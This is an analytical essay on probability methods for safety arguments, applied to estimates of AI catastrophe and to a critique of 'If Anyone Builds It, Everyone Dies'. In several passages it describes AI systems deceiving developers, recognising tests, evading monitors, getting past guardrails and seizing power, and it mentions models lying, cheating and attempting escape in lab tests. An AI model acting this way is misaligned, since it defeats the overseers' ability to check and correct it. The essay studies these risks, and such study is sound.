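An engineer may be very confident that software is correct after it passes its tests, even though the tests added little to her confidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers, in which she is about 98.5% confident before the tests and 99.49% confident after the software passes. Correct software passes 98.53% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33.07% of the time, partly because the testers have an unreliable way of telling right results from wrong ones. If the software had failed, she would still have thought it 59% likely to be correct.

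Two measures separate what the evidence added from what the assessor already believed. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, they are:

Keynes's measure = log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

Good's measure = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not-C)]

Keynes's measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the claim's probability after the evidence to its probability before. Good's measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used to break codes in the Second World War, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On both measures, zero means that the evidence makes no difference and a negative number means that it counts against the claim. The logarithms are to base 10, so a score of 1 means that the evidence multiplies the claim's probability by ten on Keynes's measure and its odds by ten on Good's.

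If evidence raises someone's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%, Keynes's measure is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call lukewarm. For the software tests it is only log(0.9949/0.985), about 0.004, because the probability that the software was correct was already 98.5%. Even a perfect proof would have scored only 0.007. Good's measure for the same tests is log(0.9853/0.3307) = 0.47, because they tripled the odds that the software was correct. Good's measure is therefore the better guide to the quality of the evidence, while Keynes's shows how much a particular person has learned from it.

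Good's measure also requires the assessor to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, which people who believe a claim tend not to consider. In the software example, 33% of incorrect software passes the tests, which shows what to improve. If the testers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, that share drops to 13% and Good's measure rises to 0.87.

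Neither measure gives the probability of the claim. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 1% to 10% scores 1 on Keynes's measure, but the claim is still probably false. People seem to confuse support with probability. In one experiment, psychologists described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the explanation that people were judging how well the description supported each claim. A detailed story about an AI takeover can mislead in the same way. Reports of AI systems deceiving people may support a story in which an AI deceives its developers and then seizes power more strongly than they support the bare claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.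 But the story is less probable than the bare claim, because it is only one of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

More evidence of the same kind soon stops helping. If the assessor already has evidence E₁, new evidence E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

so the best new evidence is something she would expect if the claim were true but would otherwise find surprising. Suppose a model has passed many tests and she thinks it 60% likely to be safe. Another round of the same tests, which a safe model passes 99% of the time and an unsafe one 97%, would raise this only to 60.5%. Now suppose that researchers can inspect the model's internal workings, and that the inspection finds nothing wrong with 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A clean result would be 65% likely overall, so it would multiply her 60% by 0.95/0.65 and take her to 88%.

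### Rules for combining steps

When a conclusion needs every step of an argument to be true, the assessor multiplies. For two steps,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

and each further step brings another factor, conditional on all the steps before it. If the steps are independent, the conditional probabilities are the same as the ordinary ones.

Often she has only a separate probability for each step and doesn't know how they are related. She can then work out limits. The steps can't all be true with a higher probability than the least probable of them. The lower limit comes from adding up the doubts, where the doubt about a step is 1 minus its probability:

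P(all steps true) ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts), or zero if that is negative

This is the sum-of-doubts rule, also known as the Fréchet lower bound. For two steps with probabilities of 80% and 70%, the lower limit on the probability that both hold is 1 − (0.2 + 0.3) = 50%. The upper limit is 70%, and if the steps are independent the probability is 56%.

A different rule applies when any one of several routes would be enough to reach an outcome. If the routes are independent, the outcome fails to happen only if every route fails:

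P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two independent routes with probabilities of 20% and 30% therefore give a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% that at least one occurs. If we don't know how the routes are related, this probability lies between 30%, the probability of the more likely route, and 50%, the sum of the two.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the product rule to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were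 true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
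| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published this estimate of about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The six numbers therefore reflect his views in 2021, but they still illustrate well how such a calculation works and where it can go wrong.

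The multiplication is valid because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, Carlsmith put the fourth premise at 65% because, if the second and third are true, companies have strong reasons to build these systems and the dangerous ones are tempting to use. Someone estimating the overall chance that AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power would probably give a lower figure, because she would also allow for the chance that nobody builds such systems. Multiplying that figure by the other five would count the same doubt twice.

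If the six numbers were separate, unconditional estimates, the conclusion could have any probability from 0 to 40%. The lower limit is zero because the premises' probabilities of being false add up to 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 2.15, which is more than 1. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely premise. The 5% figure would be correct only if the premises were related in a particular way, for instance if they were independent.

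A reader can also use conditional estimates to see how the overall probability changes when she changes her mind about a premise. AI has improved so much since 2021 that she might now treat the first two premises as certain. Multiplying the other four estimates then gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. But what she has learned since 2021 may also change those four estimates. Evidence that training reliably produces acceptable goals would lower her estimate for the third premise, and evidence that companies release systems they know to be unreliable would raise her estimate for the fourth.

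Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the exact result. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied with his mood between 1% and 10%. He thought 5% was slightly too low even on his own numbers, and would have added a percentage point or two, because AI could seize power in ways that don't satisfy all six premises. He also acknowledged that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

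### Splitting a claim into too many stages

Some critics reject this kind of estimate. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore at most about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied that he had a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

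The complaint is that if Trump had already won four stages, he would have to be a much stronger candidate than Silver supposed, so his chances in the last two should have been well above 50%. Trump's nomination alone would not show that Silver's 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Even people who know that they need conditional probabilities find it hard to imagine being so surprised by the early stages and then to change their estimates for the later ones. They may also overlook ways to skip a stage, as Trump did when he won enough delegates to avoid Silver's last stage, a contested convention.

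People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so an arguer can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into more stages. If a claim is really 50% likely and someone splits it into ten stages, the stages must average about 93% each. A cautious person who gives each stage 80% will put the whole claim at about 11%.

This mistake can exaggerate the danger of AI as easily as hide it. A sceptic might list ten things that must all go wrong before AI takes over, give each a probability of 80%, and multiply them to get an 11% chance of a takeover. A pessimist who does the same with ten problems that developers must all solve if people are to survive gets an 11% chance of survival.

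In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defends the method against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors will one day revive people who have had themselves frozen. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other plausible route to revival. He agreed that the method can mislead, but said that businesses often use it to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the final figure directly. This is a good defence of the arithmetic but a weaker one of its use for AI catastrophe, because a shop can measure how many visitors put something in their basket and how many of those go on to pay, while nobody has measurements for the later stages of an AI takeover.

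It is better to test each estimate for the mistakes the critics describe than to give up the method. The assessor can imagine reading in the news that all the earlier stages have happened, and ask whether she would still give the next stage the same probability. She can also merge some stages and see whether the final probability changes. Carlsmith did this with a three-premise version, using probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, though he thought this a limited check because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The assessor should also look for ways the conclusion could be true even if one of the stages never happened, and add their probability.

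Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% without estimating each stage of the argument must still hold some view on whether people will build dangerous systems and fail to control them, but nobody else can see what that view is.

### Adding routes that overlap

The opposite mistake is to list many routes to an outcome and add up their probabilities as if no two could happen together. Suppose someone names five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack, a pathogen or a military coup, and gives each a 10% chance. The sum is 50%, but if the routes are independent, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

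But the five routes may share a cause. Suppose each requires developers to release a system whose bad goals they failed to detect. If this is 20% likely, and each route then has an even chance of succeeding, every route is still 10% likely, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. It can't be more than 20% however many routes the arguer adds, because none of them can succeed if the developers detect the problem.

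The assessor can look for such overlaps by asking what all the routes have in common and estimating that first. She can also suppose that one route is blocked and ask how much the total should fall. If an AI that can't use a pathogen would use a cyberattack instead, blocking the pathogen route hardly reduces the danger, and that route's 10% should not have counted in full. If the routes' probabilities add up to more than 100%, some of the routes must overlap or be overestimated.

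Defenders of AI safety measures can make a similar mistake when they count safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three will fail once in a thousand times. But if a system that can deceive one safeguard can usually deceive the others, all three may fail together almost 10% of the time.

### Choosing a rule to suit the argument

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby proposed using probability logic to carry probabilities up a safety case from the evidence to the top claim. They used the product rule or, when sub-claims might be related, the sum of doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the calculated confidence keeps falling as the argument gets longer and depends very little on how the argument works. With 20 sub-claims at 95% confidence each, the product rule gives 36%, while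 the doubts sum to 100% and leave zero confidence.

These results would be correct if the top claim were that all 20 sub-claims are true. But engineers often add a sub-claim to back up another one that might be wrong. This extra support should raise their confidence in the top claim. Both old rules instead lower it, because there is one more sub-claim to doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, from December 2025, therefore starts from the particular ways in which a claim could turn out false, which they call concerns. The assessor asks which concerns each sub-claim eliminates and whether other sub-claims eliminate the same ones. There are four main cases:

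- Diverse sub-claims support the same claim by different methods that are likely to fail independently. The assessor multiplies the doubts.
- Partitioned sub-claims each cover a separate set of circumstances. She averages their confidences, giving more weight to the circumstances that account for more of the risk.
- A contained sub-claim eliminates only concerns that another sub-claim has already dealt with. It adds nothing, so she uses the higher confidence.
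- Cumulative sub-claims each depend on the success of the one before. For example, a company can withdraw a dangerous model in time only if it first detects the danger. She multiplies the conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the choice matters with three sub-claims that have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
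|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All needed and independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Cumulative | 90% × 89% × 95%, the last two conditional | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Contained | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Diverse | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

An assessor will gain much more from an hour working out which row applies than from a week refining 85% to 87%.

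Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate a diverse case with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might after a fault. Testing the program makes engineers 95% confident in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. Multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the two methods together give 99.5% confidence.

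The 99.5% figure depends on the side-claim that testing and static analysis are diverse enough to fail independently. If the engineers are only 90% confident of this, they multiply again and get 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, but 89.5% is lower than the 95% that testing gave by itself. Even if the two methods share a weakness, the tests still count as evidence, and by the rule for contained sub-claims the engineers would still be 95% confident. That makes the overall figure 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. The 89.5% is best read as a cautious minimum, because it assumes that the claim is false whenever the side-claim is.

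The rule for diverse sub-claims is the most likely to produce false confidence about AI. A developer might combine behavioural tests, monitoring and a model's own written reasoning, with a 10% doubt about each, and arrive at 99.9% confidence. But a model that recognises tests might also write misleading reasoning and avoid the monitor, so the three could fail for the same reason. The danger is greatest when the individual confidences are low. For two sub-claims at 49%, the rule gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

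Averaging can mislead too. It is correct when each sub-claim covers a different set of circumstances and only one of those sets will apply. Suppose instead that a model must be safe from both theft and sabotage, and a developer is 95% confident that it is safe from theft and 50% confident that it is safe from sabotage. The average is 72.5%, but the probability that the model is safe from both can't be higher than 50%.

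### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

Researchers had proposed many other ways to calculate confidence in safety cases. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five were based on Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another. Six used theories of evidence that represent uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

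Most of the inventors had supported their method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the examples and then changed some of the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. In one, an argument that a system was safe depended on engineers having a complete list of its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 89.5% to 86.4%. In others, the many strong sub-claims in a safety case hid a very weak one.

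Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. They multiply confidence in the other sub-claims by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so 90% and 85% give 76.5%. If confidence in the side-claim were only 0.01%, they would not calculate anything, because an assessor has to judge an argument logically sound, and settle the objections to it, before she puts numbers on it. An argument with a single weak sub-claim would fail the same requirement, because nobody would accept that sub-claim as true, and the argument would go back to its authors for repair.

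Graydon and Holloway also objected that the result can depend on how an author divides up the case. The average of one sub-claim at 95% and another at 50% is 72.5%, but if the author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, the average becomes 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, arguing that sub-claims usually follow natural divisions and that a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole campaign. Their own rule also has weights, and an honest author would divide the stronger sub-claim's weight among its ten parts, leaving the average at 72.5%. The objection still applies to an author who chooses the divisions or the weights to get a higher average.

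These replies show that the new method passes the tests the earlier ones failed, but not that its answers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway placed the burden of proof on anyone who proposes such a method, and asked for controlled experiments or historical studies before regulators rely on one. Bloomfield and Rushby offer the method as a supplement to logical review, for comparing arguments and finding weak points, and that use requires less proof.

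Requiring an argument to be sound first also limits the method's use for arguments about AI catastrophe. Carlsmith gave two of his premises a probability of 40%. An assessor following Bloomfield and Rushby would not accept either premise as true, so she would stop before calculating anything. A regulator can stop there and refuse approval, but someone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is has to apply the product rule to uncertain premises, without the protection of a prior soundness check.

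Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, point out that a number doesn't show how much its author knew, which is a separate objection to every method of this kind. Someone might say 50% about a coin because she has tossed it a thousand times, or about an AI system because she has no idea. Once the two figures go into a calculation, nobody can tell them apart. They would instead label each claim true, false or uncertain. They would use "true" or "false" only where somebody can control or monitor whether the claim holds, or where there is plenty of consistent evidence, from a trustworthy source, gathered by sound methods and open to little dispute about what it means.

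They are right about what the numbers leave out, but their labels would discard too much information. Almost every important premise about advanced AI would count as uncertain, and so would the conclusion, whether its probability was 2% or 90%. An assessor can keep more information by giving each premise a probability range and the basis for it, such as "30% to 60%, from my own judgement" or "85% to 90%, from 400 tests". Carrying the low and high values through the calculation, as Carlsmith did, shows how much the result depends on guesswork.

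### When the whole argument may be wrong

Even a correct calculation gives the probability of its conclusion only on the assumption that the argument contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this with a formula. If X is the catastrophe, then:

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|flawed) × P(flawed)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The formula gives

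10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making its estimate even smaller would achieve nothing. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference on catastrophic risks of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster caused by a physics experiment. If we put 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula in place of 10⁻⁹ and leave the rest alone, the answer is still one in a million.

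The chance that an argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the best journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Most such errors are too small to overturn a conclusion. But arguments about future AI systems rely on theories that nobody has been able to test on such systems, so their rate of serious flaws is probably much higher.

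Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. An assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, perhaps because the model recognised the tests, and she would put the risk at 2% if the argument were flawed. Her overall estimate is then 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.2%, which is about 2,000 times the developer's figure.

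The same correction lowers a prediction of near-certain doom. Ord and colleagues suggest judging separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the author has applied it properly to the case, and whether the calculations are correct. Suppose somebody argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would be 99% likely to cause a catastrophe. A reader thinks it 80% likely that the theory of how AI systems acquire their goals is adequate. If it is, she thinks it 75% likely that the argument applies it properly to the systems companies will actually build, and she is 95% confident that there is no slip in the reasoning. The argument is then sound with probability 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.57. Without it, she would have put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The formula gives

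0.99 × 0.57 + 0.10 × 0.43 ≈ 0.61

so she should be about 61% confident, not 99%. If the arguer raised his figure from 99% to 100%, hers would rise by less than one percentage point. To hold an estimate like Yampolskiy's 99% on the strength of one argument, a person would have to be almost certain that the argument had no serious flaw.

The hardest number to choose is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flaw only undercuts the argument, so the reader should use the estimate she would have had without the argument. Critics of a gloomy argument sometimes use zero instead, and critics of a reassuring one may use a number close to 100%. In the doom example, a critic who used zero instead of 10% would get an overall probability of 56%. The difference is modest because the argument is more likely than not to be sound, and it would be much larger for an argument the reader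 hardly trusted.

The correction matters much less for less extreme estimates. If Carlsmith's argument is 30% likely to be flawed, and a reader would say 2% without it, his 5.1% becomes 0.051 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3, or about 4.2%. Correcting his estimate would also be partly double counting, because Carlsmith had already tried to adjust his probabilities for his sense that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong.

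A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the problem if its flaws are independent of the first's. Suppose another team uses different methods and also concludes that the developer's model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If this argument also has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. If the risk would still be 2% in that case, the overall estimate falls from about 0.2% to about 0.02%. But if both teams relied on the same tests, and the model recognised them, both arguments would fail together and the estimate would stay at 0.2%.

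## A worked case for catastrophe: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that governments should ban its development worldwide. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their claim is unusually definite, and they answer many objections in a long online supplement, so an assessor can follow the argument through several rounds of criticism and reply.

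### What the book claims

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A superintelligence here is a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The claim is conditional and undated, and it leaves almost no room for doubt. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI.

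Barrett and colleagues restate the thesis as "building superintelligence with current techniques causes 'civilisational catastrophe'". They divide it into four subclaims, all of which must be true. The table adds the main schemes behind each subclaim and an unstated premise it needs.

| Subclaim | What it holds | Main schemes | Hidden premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Abilities grow with computing power and data, and nothing blocks the way to superintelligence | Extending a trend | Whatever raises test scores also produces strategic ability |
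| Unaligned | Nobody can specify or inspect the goals that training produces, systems will seek power, and mere indifference to people is lethal | Analogy, general theory | Training misses the intended goals by enough to matter |
| Overpowers | A misaligned superintelligence would escape containment and gain a decisive advantage over humanity | Analogy, cause to effect | People have no comparable AI on their side |
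| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and the system hides its goals until people have lost control | Analogy | Lessons from weaker systems don't carry over |

Barrett and colleagues call this one interpretation, and it differs from the book's claim in two important ways. Its conclusion is civilisational catastrophe, which is easier to establish than the death of everyone. It also drops the condition about present understanding. If researchers kept current techniques but learned to read a model's goals, the restated claim would still apply, but Yudkowsky and Soares's would not.

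"Reachable" is needed for the forecast that AI *will* cause a catastrophe, but not for the conditional claim, because "if anyone builds it" already supposes that somebody has. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, reproduces a summary by the reviewer Peter Wildeford. His first point is that superintelligence is possible and will happen eventually, and it doesn't mention current techniques.

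### Getting to superintelligence

Barrett and colleagues cite the rising test scores of successive GPT, Gemini and Claude models as evidence that abilities grow with computing power and data. Kraus lists the book's own reasons: some executives plan to build superintelligence and would profit from it, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than people. The point about physics shows only that some technique could work. The test scores are evidence about current techniques. That evidence has become stronger since the book came out, but progress is still fastest on tasks that a computer can score.

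Progress could therefore slow before AI becomes much better than people at strategy or persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they predict only that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, not when. This accounts for a delay, but not for a change in how AI is trained. Barrett and colleagues note that the book leaves out other ways of training AI that might be safer, and its claim would not cover a superintelligence built in one of those ways.

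### Why its goals would be wrong

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can predict what the model will do by reading those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They use "wants" to describe how an AI behaves, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces and sets traps. They argue that any training for success produces wants of this kind. They rely heavily on a comparison with human evolution to argue that the wants will be the wrong ones, and they use instrumental convergence to argue that wrong wants are dangerous.

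Barrett and colleagues also list direct evidence from experiments with simple agents. In CoinRun, a video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end anyway. Barrett and colleagues note that extending such results to language models is contested.

*Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The republished review adds some evidence against this objection. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get a transcript's author "punished", and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. They seem to have acted on a preference unrelated to the quality of the work, which supports the premise that a capable AI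 will come to want things. But sparing someone from punishment is hardly an alien purpose, so the result is also mild evidence against the premise that these wants will be bad for people.

Collier's *More Was Possible* develops this second point. The most capable systems learn from human writing, and when they have harmed people, the reasons have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people coming back. The book's example of an alien mind is "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up Roose's marriage, but developers have since made such open hostility very rare.

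Collier also points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If that reason is sound, it applies whether people grow AI or craft it, and the book's chapter on growing AI is irrelevant. Otherwise, the book needs to weigh evidence from present systems, including evidence that developers have corrected a good deal of bad behaviour.

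*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, replies to the hope that AI will be partly kind. They write that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. If engineers gave a superintelligence every human value except the love of novelty, it might make people repeat the same "best" day forever. A system that cared about "people" might count nematodes among them and build a paradise for worms.

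These examples show that a near miss could be terrible if the AI had complete control and pursued its values to the limit. They don't show how far present training misses the target, or that a trained system would pursue its values that far. The supplement also concedes that people could hit the target in principle, and says only that they are unlikely to do so by rushing, which is a much weaker claim than the book's thesis.

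Kraus thinks perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI could help with alignment research, the work of giving AI systems acceptable goals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. *TASTE* supports the second point somewhat, since even experienced researchers often disagreed about which research proposal was better. But some useful work comes in pieces that people can check, and Kraus finds it hard to rule out AI systems capable enough to contribute and safe enough to use.

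### Whether it would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. They point out that the switches in a computer chip are much faster than neurons, that an AI could copy itself in minutes, and that it could discover strategies nobody anticipates. But the analogy leaves out that a modern army arrives with its weapons, fuel and supply lines, whereas a new superintelligence would have to get these from the people who own them.

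Three chapters of the book describe how an AI called Sable might do this. It gets past its guardrails, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a full superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. Kraus treats these steps as opportunities to stop Sable. AI companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything it writes. He also finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI of causing the plague.

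He adds that by then there might be billions of other capable AI agents, which could help people resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, so they might cooperate with one another instead. This reply works only if alignment fails for most systems, so the argument about who would win depends heavily on the argument about goals.

Even an AI that won might find it difficult to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, discusses a study he led of this question, which covered nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control could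 order some people to kill others, and would have billions of years to finish.

That is a good answer to whether an AI could kill everyone, but an AI securely in control might have no reason to do so. Vermeer's objection therefore weakens the claim that everyone would certainly die, but hardly affects the case that humans would permanently lose control.

### Only one chance

People can't learn from their own extinction, so the dispute is about how much they can learn beforehand. Collier argues that if AI improves gradually, people will have more than one try at controlling it. She complains that the book spends only two sentences on the sudden jump in ability that would take those extra tries away. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also finds an unstated assumption in the book that there is a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence.

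*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Experience of spaceflight would help us deflect it, but we would still have only one try. Similarly, people can learn from weak AI systems, but there will still be a first system able to take over. The reply also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares kept Sable from improving itself much until after humanity has lost power, to show that their argument doesn't need a sudden jump.

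Gradual progress doesn't remove the first dangerous attempt, as the reply says, but first attempts sometimes succeed. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares praise the Apollo programme, in which six of the seven spacecraft sent to land on the moon succeeded, including the first. They explain that NASA's engineers understood every component of their rocket, whereas AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding its cause.

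So the argument depends on how well lessons from one system carry over to a more capable one. Developers could test this by applying the same safety training to successive generations of models and checking whether it works less well each time. This would partly answer *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which objects that the book's argument can't be tested. But the test couldn't rule out a failure that appears only when a system is able to take over.

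Barrett and colleagues' reconstruction is more definite about warnings than Yudkowsky and Soares are. It has the AI hide its goals until people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe" in the supplement when they consider whether there will be warning shots, and they list models that have already lied, cheated and tried to escape in laboratory tests. They mainly doubt that people would know what to do with a warning.

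Their example, in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, is the submersible *Titan*. In July 2022 its passengers heard a loud bang, and sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the vessel imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is also unclear which warning signs from today's AI are real and which are role-play. A commenter on *A non-review* gives one reason to expect a clearer warning. An AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more powerful AIs to come later.

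### Simplifications that are true enough

Barrett and colleagues also looked for what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods. These are simplifications that aren't literally true but are true enough for the purpose and make something important easier to see. Physicists, for example, treat a surface as frictionless to study how objects slide. An ordinary assumption is different because it may turn out to be true. The trial considered four candidates from the book's argument:

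| Simplification | Verdict in the trial |
|---|---|
| Abilities grow with computing power and data | True enough of the past, but may stop being so before superintelligence |
| Nobody can inspect or list all the goals of an AI trained with current techniques | True enough, though confidence about future systems needs more theory |
| AI systems trained by reinforcement learning have the goal of seeking power | True enough |
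| A powerful misaligned AI hides its misalignment until it is confident of winning | True enough |

The verdict on power-seeking is too generous. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for successful actions, and Barrett and colleagues reason that this teaches it to seek power as a means to success. But the system would learn this only if gaining power earned more reward during training, and developers can penalise attempts to gain it.

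Whether a simplification is true enough also depends on its purpose. An engineer designing a secure container for an AI can sensibly treat it as power-seeking, because if she is wrong, the container will only have more safeguards than it needs. An assessor estimating the probability of catastrophe can't do the same, because she would be assuming a large part of what "unaligned" is supposed to establish. Physicists can also measure how far a real surface departs from a frictionless one, but nobody has a comparable measurement for power-seeking. The assessor should record this simplification as an open objection.

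The other verdicts raise smaller problems. It seems literally true that nobody can list all of a current model's goals, so that claim is an assumption rather than a falsehood. An AI that gambles on a 10% chance of success would not fit the description of one that waits until it is confident.

### How far the trial got

Barrett and colleagues showed that people can set out the book's argument as a structured case and raise defeaters against it. They suspected that it would be hard to dismiss all the significant defeaters and that this would prevent the usual assessment of residual doubt and confidence, which they did not complete. They also ran out of time to write the statement in which a decision-maker shows that she understands the case.

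They classify superintelligence as a system without predecessors or a mature theory, so nobody can check the answer or the argument against experience. For such systems, they recommend increasing understanding through iterative development or gradual deployment. Yudkowsky and Soares would see this as the danger they describe, since one of the steps could kill everyone. The advice is safe only if people can tell how close they are to a system that could take over.

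An assessor's record of the main objections might look like this:

| Objection | What it attacks | Status | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress may stall before strategic ability | A premise of "reachable" | Open | Results on tasks without checkable answers |
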